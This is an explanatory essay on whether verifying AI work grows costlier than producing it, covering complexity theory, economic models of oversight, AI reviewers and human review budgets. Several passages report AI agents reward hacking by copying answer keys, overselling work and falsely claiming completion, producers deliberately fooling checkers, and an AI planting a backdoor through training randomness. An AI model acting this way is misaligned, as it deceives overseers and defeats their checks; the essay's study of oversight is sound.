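# Whether the cost of verifying AI behavior grows faster than AI capability

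## What it means for checking to cost more than producing

Verifying AI behavior means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, that an AI system or its output meets a stated requirement. Examples include a programmer reviewing code from a model and a laboratory testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. Verification takes computer time, money and human attention, and so does producing the behavior being verified. The checking ratio is the verification cost of a piece of work divided by its production cost. Researchers disagree about how this ratio will change as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks. If it rises, people will have to leave more of the work unchecked or give less of it to AI.

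Some work takes far less effort to check than to do. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number, the product of two large primes, and the difficulty of factoring such numbers protects RSA encryption. Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored it on September 19, 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the job at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or nearly a billion seconds of work for one graphics chip. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can multiply them on a laptop in far less than a thousandth of a second and confirm that they produce the original number, without trusting Weis, Claude or the software.

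If a program reads files, one file that crashes it proves that the program is faulty. Showing that no file crashes it means ruling out every possible file, and there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million files under 64 megabytes, too many to test. A mathematical proof can cover them all at once, but a short proof may not exist.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 entry points into those libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and it applies to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, not a physical machine.

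### One output, one run, a whole policy, a capability

Much of the disagreement about checking costs arises because people are thinking of checking different things. The simplest thing to check is a single output, such as a factorization, a software patch or a legal memo. The checker compares the output with a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as correct or acceptable.

An AI agent, a system that takes many steps with tools to complete a task, can produce a correct output by unacceptable means, such as finding the answer key and copying it. To catch that, someone has to examine the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did. The evaluation organization METR does this routinely. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a search through test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent earns a passing score without doing the task as intended.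 Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs. A trajectory can be very long, but it is finite and contains only what actually happened.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in every situation it could meet, including situations that never come up in testing. Approving a policy is therefore much closer to the crash question than to the factoring one. If testers sample about 3,000 independent runs and see no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but only for situations drawn from the same mix as the sample. Results on planning and on model checking, which tests a design against every state it can reach, show how quickly the full set of situations can outgrow any sample.

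The last thing to check is what a model is capable of, and the work involved depends on whether the claim is that it can or cannot do something. One successful demonstration shows that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out success with every prompt, set of tools and amount of computing that someone might try. METR therefore tries different software setups on a small set of tasks before starting its main test of around 1,000 runs. Even then, a failure may be due to a poor setup rather than a limit of the model.

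These objects also have different production costs. The natural comparison for the cost of checking an output or a trajectory is the cost of that one run, while for a policy or a capability it is the cost of training the model. Checking a policy can cost thousands of times more than checking a run and still cost little per use if the policy then carries out millions of runs.

### Classes of difficulty

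Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Several of its classes can be defined by how hard it is to check an answer.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. One example is checking whether two given numbers multiply to a third.

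NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku: a solution can be painstaking to find, but checking a finished grid takes seconds. (The theory needs grids that can grow, since any problem of one fixed size is technically easy.)

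For problems in coNP, the "no" answers have short certificates. One example is the question of whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. A single setting that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no", while a "yes" may have no short proof. The crash question has this form when the program reads inputs of a fixed length and stops within a fixed number of steps.

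PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. One example is deciding whether a player has a winning strategy from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A strategy has to include an answer to every move the opponent could make at every turn, so it can be exponentially long when written out in full.

For a problem in NEXPTIME, a "yes" answer has a certificate, but it may be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes a map with 2^n countries by computing whether any two of them share a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be colored with three colors so that no neighbors match. The certificate lists one color per country, and at n = 100 the list would be too long for any computer to store or read.

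Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm solves them correctly on every input. The standard example, which Alan Turing found in 1936, is determining whether a given program ever stops. If some procedure always answered this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of its answer. The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

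AI systems have lately settled many open questions in the field, so how much of this rests on unproven conjecture has been changing from month to month. Whether P equals NP was still open on December 5, 2026, according to Eisele. Most computer scientists expect the two to differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the chance that they do at 96 percent on November 24, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ either, since that would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, coNP would collapse into P as well, and the bounded crash question could be answered in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin caution that a proof of P = NP need not supply a method fast enough to use.

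Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than NP. The hardest problems in NEXPTIME therefore cannot be solved in polynomial time, and they have no general system of short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Nearly all of these results concern the worst case, meaning the most computation that any input of a given size requires. A problem can be hard in the worst case but usually easy. In factoring, for example, finding a first factor is trivial for half of all whole numbers because they are even. RSA-896 is hard to factor because its makers multiplied two primes of equal length, which is about the worst input for the known methods. Similarly, software that solves logical formulas can solve industrial problems with millions of variables, though every known method needs more than polynomial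 time on some inputs.

An algorithm's behavior on very large inputs can also differ from its behavior on inputs that anyone will meet. An extreme example came in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, as Cook (2026) put it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, that the worst-case time to decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment is exponential. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential. A Claude model had found the core of the method with 14 million tokens of output, where a token is a fragment of text. OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, then calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version of its algorithm that attains the main bound just tries every possibility on any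 input with fewer than 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses. No formula that fits in any computer is that large. The refutation therefore removes the basis for every theorem that assumed the hypothesis, but OpenAI's algorithm doesn't speed up any computation that anyone can run.

Similarly, a theorem that checking policies is hard in the worst case rules out a method that is quick on every policy. It doesn't establish how hard it is to check the policies engineers build, and they may be able to design policies that are easy to check. But easy typical cases are reassuring only when nobody is choosing the inputs. A capable AI system could deliberately look for hard cases to get something past its checkers, much as a cryptographer looks for primes whose product is hard to factor.

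### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that checking costs are growing faster than AI capability can mean that total spending on checking is rising. This is close to certain if AI systems do more work, and it is not alarming in itself, just as it is not alarming when a growing company pays more for audits.

It can also mean that the checking ratio goes up, so that each dollar of AI work needs more checking than before. This is the increase that would make oversight unaffordable in the long run, but total spending on checking can rise sharply without it.

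It can also mean that the number of human hours goes up. Hours and cost can diverge completely, as they did when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Yet the next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working toward a proof of the conjecture, thought that OpenAI's proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

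How much work that proof took to verify depends on the requirement. If the theorem only has to be true, a computer does most of the checking, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. (Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found the Lean statement correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.) If mathematicians have to understand why the theorem is true, verification could take an enormous amount of expert time.

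### The growth exponent

A simple model makes the claim about the ratio precise. Let P be production cost and V verification cost, and suppose that

$V = k \times P^b$

The number b is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by P gives a checking ratio of $k \times P^{b-1}$, which rises with P if b is above 1 and falls if b is below 1.

| Growth exponent b | Checking cost when P grows tenfold | Checking ratio when P grows tenfold | Checking ratio when P grows a thousandfold |
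|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as high | falls by about 37% | about a quarter as high |
| 1.0 | 10 times as high | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as high | rises by about 58% | about 4 times as high |

Total checking cost goes up in every row. Small differences in b hardly matter over one tenfold step and matter a lot over several.

The constant k sets the starting level, and it can obscure the trend across a wide range of job sizes. With b = 0.8, k = 10 and costs in dollars, the ratio of checking cost to production cost falls as jobs get larger, but checking still costs more than producing for every job that costs less than $100,000 to produce. So checking can cost more than producing without its cost growing faster, and vice versa.

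Factoring has a very small exponent. The website *Is RSA broken?* estimated on December 1, 2026 that RSA-2048, a number of a commonly used size, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Checking the answer by multiplying the factors with the schoolbook method would take only about five times as many steps as it would for RSA-896. These two ratios imply a b of roughly 0.07.

Matrix multiplication is much closer to the dividing line. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that checking a product takes only about $n^2$. To test whether A times B equals C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the answer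 with C times r. A wrong C fails this test at least half the time, so twenty repetitions leave less than one chance in a million of missing the error. The exponent relating checking steps to producing steps is 2 divided by 9/4, or about 0.89. Against the ordinary multiplication method, which takes about $n^3$ steps, it is 0.67. The exponent therefore depends on both the producing method and the checking method, and a faster way of producing can raise it.

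Real AI work need not follow a power law. An exponent fitted to short tasks may not hold for long ones. A stricter requirement or a higher level of confidence also changes both k and b.

### Time horizon and the price of tokens

The most widely used unit for capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR times experts on each task, runs the AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. For OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes in a fraction of the human time.

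METR counts only coherent tasks, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A reviewer can check separate problems one at a time with the same effort for each, so total effort grows in proportion to the number of problems (a growth exponent of 1). But in a long debugging job, each fix can expose new problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones, so the reviewer may have to follow the whole history.

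METR's time-horizon measure is biased toward tasks whose outputs are easiest to check. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have success criteria that a computer can score. METR found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. In May 2026 it also warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

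Token prices keep falling, which raises the ratio of checking cost to production cost when people do some of the checking. If an agent and an AI reviewer are billed at the same rates, a price drop makes the run and the AI review cheaper by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But the cost of a human reviewer's time doesn't fall with token prices. Suppose a run costs 100 dollars in tokens, and checking it takes 20 dollars in tokens and 50 dollars of a person's time, for a ratio of 0.7. If token prices fall tenfold, the run costs 10 dollars and the check costs 52, so the ratio rises to 5.2 even though the agent and its reviewers do the same work as before.

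## The case that checking will fall behind

The most developed argument that checking will fall behind starts from the fact that people's time doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI agents take over more and more of the work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can operate across many kinds of task.) They conclude that the human capacity to check what the agents did has replaced intelligence as the limit on growth in such an economy.

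### Two cost curves

Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is what it costs to have an agent do the task:

$c_A = \dfrac{H}{K_C \times (A + K_{IP})}$

Here H measures how complicated the task is, K_C is the amount of compute, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is firms' private knowledge, such as logs of past cases. Doubling either compute or the total stock of knowledge halves the cost.

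The cost to verify depends on people:

$c_H = \dfrac{w \times t}{S}$

Here w is the expert's wage, S is their accumulated experience, and t is the time until the result proves right or wrong. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if the inspection takes an hour, because the checker is responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

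The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Agents are cheaper when automating a task costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to check a task when verifying it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay to check it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the gap widens. Take 100 tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest. A person charges $100 for any of them, and the budget for checking is $60 per task. At first, an agent's work on task n costs 2.5n dollars and checking it costs n dollars. Agents then cost no more than people on tasks 1 to 40, and people can afford to check tasks 1 to 60, so they can check everything the agents do.

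If compute doubles twice, experts' experience may hold steady, or it may erode because they get half of it from tasks that agents have not yet taken over and half from training exercises.

| Compute | Tasks agents take | Affordable to check, experience steady | Affordable to check, experience eroding | Unchecked, experience steady | Unchecked, experience eroding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
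| 2x | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4x | 100 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

On task 40, the checking ratio rises from 0.4 to 1.6 if experience holds steady and to 3.2 if it declines. At any one moment in this example, the growth exponent across the tasks is exactly 1, so harder tasks are not disproportionately hard to check. The ratio rises only because production gets cheaper over time.

The widening gap follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. If compute grows without limit and human experience doesn't, agents eventually take over every task, while people can still check only some of them. Catalini and colleagues take the growth of compute and the size of the verification budget as given, so their model doesn't predict how fast the gap will widen.

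### Why firms would use unchecked work

Firms may keep automating even where they can't afford to check, as task 80 shows. After two doublings of compute, an agent does the task for $50, but a check costs $80 even with steady experience. Checked agent work therefore costs $130, while a person costs $100. A firm that insists on checking should hire the person, but it will then compete with firms that skip the check and pay $50.

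Skipping the check saves the firm money as long as others bear most of the harm. Suppose unchecked work on this task has a one in ten chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The expected harm is $100, but if the firm pays only a fifth of it, unchecked work costs the firm a total of $70, which is still less than the person costs. If the firm had to pay for all of the damage, the person would be the cheapest option. That is why Catalini and colleagues favor strict liability and mandatory insurance, which raise how much a firm is willing to spend on checking.

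They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work looks like good work until the damage appears. One of their examples is a codebase that passes every functional test and contains a security hole deep in its dependencies. They measure the harm as

$X = (1 - \tau)(1 - s)L$

where L is the amount of agent work, s the share of it that people check, and τ how well the agents' aims match what people want. With τ at 0.9, the last row of the table gives 7 bad tasks out of 100 if experience erodes.

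The forecast varies by industry. Firms are expected to keep paying for expert checkers where failure is expensive for them, as in health care, finance and defense. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT's business school, describes software as a field where AI systems already write more code than anyone can realistically audit, and the code often ships anyway.

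### Losing the people who can check

Experience erodes in the model because people learn to check work by doing it. In the simplest version it settles at

$S = \dfrac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$

where T_m is the time people spend on work that agents could learn to do, T_sim is time spent on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which skills fade. When agents take over entry-level work, T_m falls, and the next generation of experts is worse at checking unless someone pays for more practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent, relative to other workers, in occupations exposed to AI. That is evidence of fewer junior jobs, and it will take years to find out whether it leads to worse senior checkers. The same research found that employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists people's judgment.

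Senior experts face what the paper calls the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract or an engineer rejects its code, the correction becomes training data, which reduces the need for the expert. Experts as a group would gain by withholding this data, but each one is better off selling it before a competitor does. However, the authors acknowledge in their advice to companies that records of what experts rejected, and why, also make checking cheaper.

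Another part of the theory is hard to reconcile with the junior loop. In an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so the best experts cost more per check even though they work faster. Taken literally, this formula makes inexperienced checkers cheaper, so a loss of experience would lower the cost of checking. The two are consistent only if wages also rise when experts become rare, which the formula leaves out.

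### Steps that arrive faster than people can review them

Checkers who already have the experience may lose it too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users are supposed to follow an agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and instructions to those tools, but agents produce these faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds and carefully reviewing each step takes a minute, one agent needs six full-time reviewers. Instead, users develop "approval fatigue", in which they keep approving but stop paying attention.

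Mitchell and colleagues also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moments when it fails. They apply her point to AI agents in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, a tired user's approvals will reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

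Some of the evidence for lasting harm is thin, including developers' own accounts of losing focus and a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize.

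Their remedies include rest breaks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, all of which add to the time and effort of checking. They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before reviewing it as a batch. This weakens the argument from speed, since nobody has to approve every step as it happens, but batch review doesn't help with actions that can't be undone.

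### Whether checking is easier than producing at all

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has questioned the common belief that checking is generally easier than producing. People often support this belief by pointing to P and NP. But problems only count as NP if their "yes" answers are easy to check, so checking is bound to look easy there. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

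The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a program doesn't obviously stop, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. A customer can also demand evidence along with the work. No one knows a quick way to confirm that a large number such as RSA-896 is the product of two primes from the number alone, but the check is trivial if the supplier hands over the primes.

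Wentworth answered that the dangerous cases look fine, especially if whoever produced the work was searching for something that would fool the checker. Christiano countered that a second AI can search for the flaw, and that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it. For instance, he found that laypeople can fairly quickly recognize the tricks in contests for writing malicious C code that looks innocent, once the tricks are explained. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice the tricks that are hard to recognize, so not having seen any proves little. I think Christiano has the stronger argument about finding individual flaws, because in software a working attack proves that the flaw is real, but confirming individual flaws can't show that none are left.

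The ratio of checking work to production work also has an upper limit when a question has a definite answer. A checker can ignore the submitted answer, solve the problem again and compare the results. This takes about as much work as producing the answer, for a ratio of about 1. It only helps if the checker has a trustworthy way to solve the problem, because running the same untrusted AI again gives a second untrusted answer.

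Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many flaws a check has to catch. Christiano gave everyday examples, such as reviewing a paper taking less work than writing one. Wentworth thought this was true only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of their disagreement about AI to whether checking is generally easy, which would make delegating work generally viable. Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easy, and thinks buyers miss a lot of flaws in household goods. A buyer with a flawed refrigerator is still better off than one who tried to build a refrigerator, so delegation can be worthwhile even when checking is poor, but this is much less reassuring if the hidden flaw is in an AI system with access to a power grid.

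### When AI systems do the checking

The weakest part of the economic argument is its treatment of checking as mainly human work. Catalini and colleagues do allow for AI checkers, whose cost is ξ/K_C, where ξ is the computation a check needs. With AI checkers, cheaper compute lowers both costs by the same proportion, so the checking ratio stays the same, as it does when token prices fall. Cheaper compute also closes the gap. If an AI check initially costs $80 on any task, one doubling of compute cuts that to $40, which brings every task within the $60 budget.

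They argue that AI checking only appears to close the gap, because a checker that resembles the agent is likely to accept the agent's mistakes and give the firm false confidence. In the model, agents drift from human aims in proportion to the gap, and AI checking multiplies the drift by a "correlation penalty" that they assume is much larger than 1. They don't estimate the penalty, although the case against AI checking depends on its size.

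Correlated mistakes also limit how much additional reviews can catch. If each reviewer independently misses a tenth of errors, three reviews together miss one error in a thousand. But if 5 percent of errors fool every reviewer, adding reviews can't bring the miss rate below 5 percent.

There is good evidence that AI systems share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Models used as judges overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, so it may not carry over fully to open-ended work. But *Decision Models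 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in grading too, even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

AI judges can also be biased toward AI work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews highest. An AI judge rated those reviews 310 for overall usefulness, on the Elo scale used in chess, and rated reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 2490. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, which is easier to check.

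Catalini and colleagues recommend using checkers from different model families. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7 percent of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised that to 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from diversity. Diversity may also be getting harder to achieve, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them.

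Firms that rely on AI checkers then have to find out how good the checkers are. *Pramana* (2026) describes this as a regress: measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, and getting those is the problem the judge was meant to solve. Planting errors, as Song did, avoids this because the tester knows the answers in advance, but it measures only how well a checker finds the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

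## The case that checking can stay affordable

Researchers who expect checking to keep up with AI capability give two independent reasons. One is that judging a piece of work usually takes less effort than doing it. The other is that the cost of a check matters more than its difficulty in principle, and that AI systems can lower that cost.

### Judging is usually easier than doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its plan for training AI systems on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" could mean less labor or fewer insights, or it could have a formal meaning like those in complexity theory. In the plan, a person who need not know how to do the task rates what an agent achieved. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to earn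 high predicted ratings.

They noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because picking one of two answers takes no effort, while judging it may take a lot. They argued that evaluating is again easier than answering if the person also demands an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

For work that a person can't rate unaided, they proposed getting help from agents that have already learned easier tasks. Someone judging a large program could have one agent test it and another look for security holes. The assumption then has to hold for the agents' work too. Early evidence was encouraging. Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, reported in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people found 50 percent more flaws with a model's critiques than without them, though on a task that people don't find hard.

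Paul Christiano argued from experience in research and development that, in almost every field, checking work seemed much easier than producing it. Engineers can test a new chip far more easily than they can build one, and physicists found it much easier to confirm that general relativity explains the observations than to come up with the theory.

Leike estimated that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, a checking ratio of about 0.012. When two committees judged the same papers, they still agreed on 77 percent of the decisions to accept or reject. However, the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

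Leike also listed exceptions. Nutritional supplements are often poor or contaminated because buyers have no laboratory to test them in. Leike thought it could be easier to rewrite code from scratch than to find its flaw when a reviewer can't run the code because they suspect it hides an attack.

A bigger problem for estimating cost is that these comparisons are between a person's effort to judge work and a person's effort to do it. Suppose an AI system writes the NeurIPS paper for $50 in tokens, and reviewers' time costs $100 an hour. The same 12 hours of review would then cost $1,200, for a checking ratio of 24, even though reviewing the paper is still far easier for a person than writing it.

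### What makes a task easy to check

AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares the effort of doing various tasks with the effort of checking them. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly check whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as calculating it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

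The answer depends on the requirement. A layperson can see that a website loads and shows photos, but not whether it leaks passwords.

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Suppose that reading a program carefully costs $100, writing thorough tests costs $10,000, and running them costs $1. The tests pay for themselves after about a hundred programs, and after ten thousand the average check has cost $2, including the cost of writing the tests. This is a strong reason to expect cheap checking of tasks that AI systems attempt repeatedly, but advance work helps much less with a one-off project.

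Wei gives five conditions that make a task easy to check. The table shows how they apply to the bison diet and to a geometry problem, fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve system has made progress on problems like this by generating and scoring many candidate solutions.

| Condition | Packing hexagons | Finding a healthier diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes, smaller is better | Partly, since people weigh health effects differently |
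| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with a separate group of people for each diet |
| The check closely tracks real quality | Yes | No, people differ and stray from their diets |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by size | Yes, by health outcomes |

### Ability grows fastest where checks are cheap

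According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a check scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A check that takes one second can produce millions of scores in the time a diet trial takes to produce one.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them. But hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, as Wei says, so few cases could have contradicted the law.

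The tasks AI systems do badly are better evidence. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. By contrast, Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research, partly because it is "pretty verifiable". Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's research on overseeing advanced AI had focused on hard tasks without clear criteria for much of 2025 and had made little progress on them.

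The law therefore predicts that AI systems will lag on work whose quality takes years to show or is a matter of judgment, such as choosing which research to pursue or deciding whether a new model is safe. Because deciding whether a model is safe is a form of checking, AI systems could improve faster at producing work than at some of the checking people most need.

In the short run, the law favors lower checking costs, since AI systems take over easily checked work first. But firms also give them work that nobody can check well, and training then rewards whatever passes a weak check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about using AI agents for safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so each remaining error is likely to cost more to find.

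### When important properties are hard to judge

John Wentworth's main objection is that the properties people can easily check rarely include all the ones that matter. In a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes getting a sore neck at a desk and taking some time to notice that the screen had been at a bad angle all along. In AI, Wentworth argues, a single hard-to-check property can rule out delegation if human survival depends on it.

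Some readers replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, while the case for delegation requires only that checking be easier than producing. That is a fair reading of Christiano and Leike, but it doesn't settle whether people can do the checking. Checking a very hard piece of work could take a tenth of the effort of producing it and still be more than anyone can manage.

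Leike replied that if safety research were no easier to evaluate than to do, purely human safety research would also be in trouble, because a person who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. Leike would reject any work that an AI system can't justify. For example, a system may be right that a large number is prime, but if it can't give any evidence, its users should throw out the code that relies on the claim and run something slower. This keeps checking easy, but users lose the work that the system can't justify, even when it is correct.

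Critics also doubt that everyday examples apply when a producer is trying to deceive the checker. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four color theorem for eleven years before someone found the flaw, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone. Christiano replied that making a chip that only seems useful is probably much harder than making a useful one, so a producer who just wants approval will usually make something useful. This argument is persuasive when the tests are thorough and the producer wants only approval, but it is weaker when the producer wants to do harm and has the skill to hide it. Leike gives the example of an AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, which a reviewer would miss if they didn't know it was possible.

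### Reducing the human time each action needs

In the 2024 essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers AI systems that take a great many actions. People could understand any one of these actions if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many to spend that long on each. Shlegeris thinks this situation matters more in practice than the one often raised in discussions of overseeing advanced AI, where an action is so subtle that no person could ever understand it.

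Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that are powerful but not much smarter than people. A company that spent its whole budget investigating one action by such a system would very probably find out whether the action was dangerous. Companies will instead set a budget for each action, which will determine how subtle a problem their reviewers can catch. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that understanding them would cost more than the entire project, in which case it doesn't matter whether checking them is too difficult or too expensive.

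The practical aim is then to get better checking from each hour of human time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, and it has 10,000 hours of expert time to check them. Divided equally, that time allows 36 seconds per action. If an AI filter picks out the most suspicious 1 percent, the experts can spend an hour on each of those. The total expert time is the same, but safety now depends on how many dangerous actions are among the 990,000 that no person looks at.

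Checking can also cause delays by leaving agents idle while they wait for approval. But in training, larger models may learn more from each human judgment, so developers could collect far fewer judgments and spend much more on each.

OpenAI's automated code reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens that the writing model had used. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested the reviewer with different token budgets in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. As the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by a person. The test counted only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs all the reviewers miss.

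The reviewer also saves human time by staying quiet. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report the findings with the highest net value:

$p \times S - H - (1 - p) \times F$

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the cost saved by catching the bug, H is the cost of a person's time to confirm the finding, and F is the damage from a false alarm.

Suppose a possible bug would cost $500 and has a 5 percent chance of being real. If looking into it takes $20 of a person's time and a false alarm does $10 of damage to trust in the tool, the expected value of reporting it is $25 − $20 − $9.50, or −$4.50. The tool should leave it out, which means missing a real bug in one such case out of twenty. This kind of checking is cheap partly because it involves accepting less confidence in the result.

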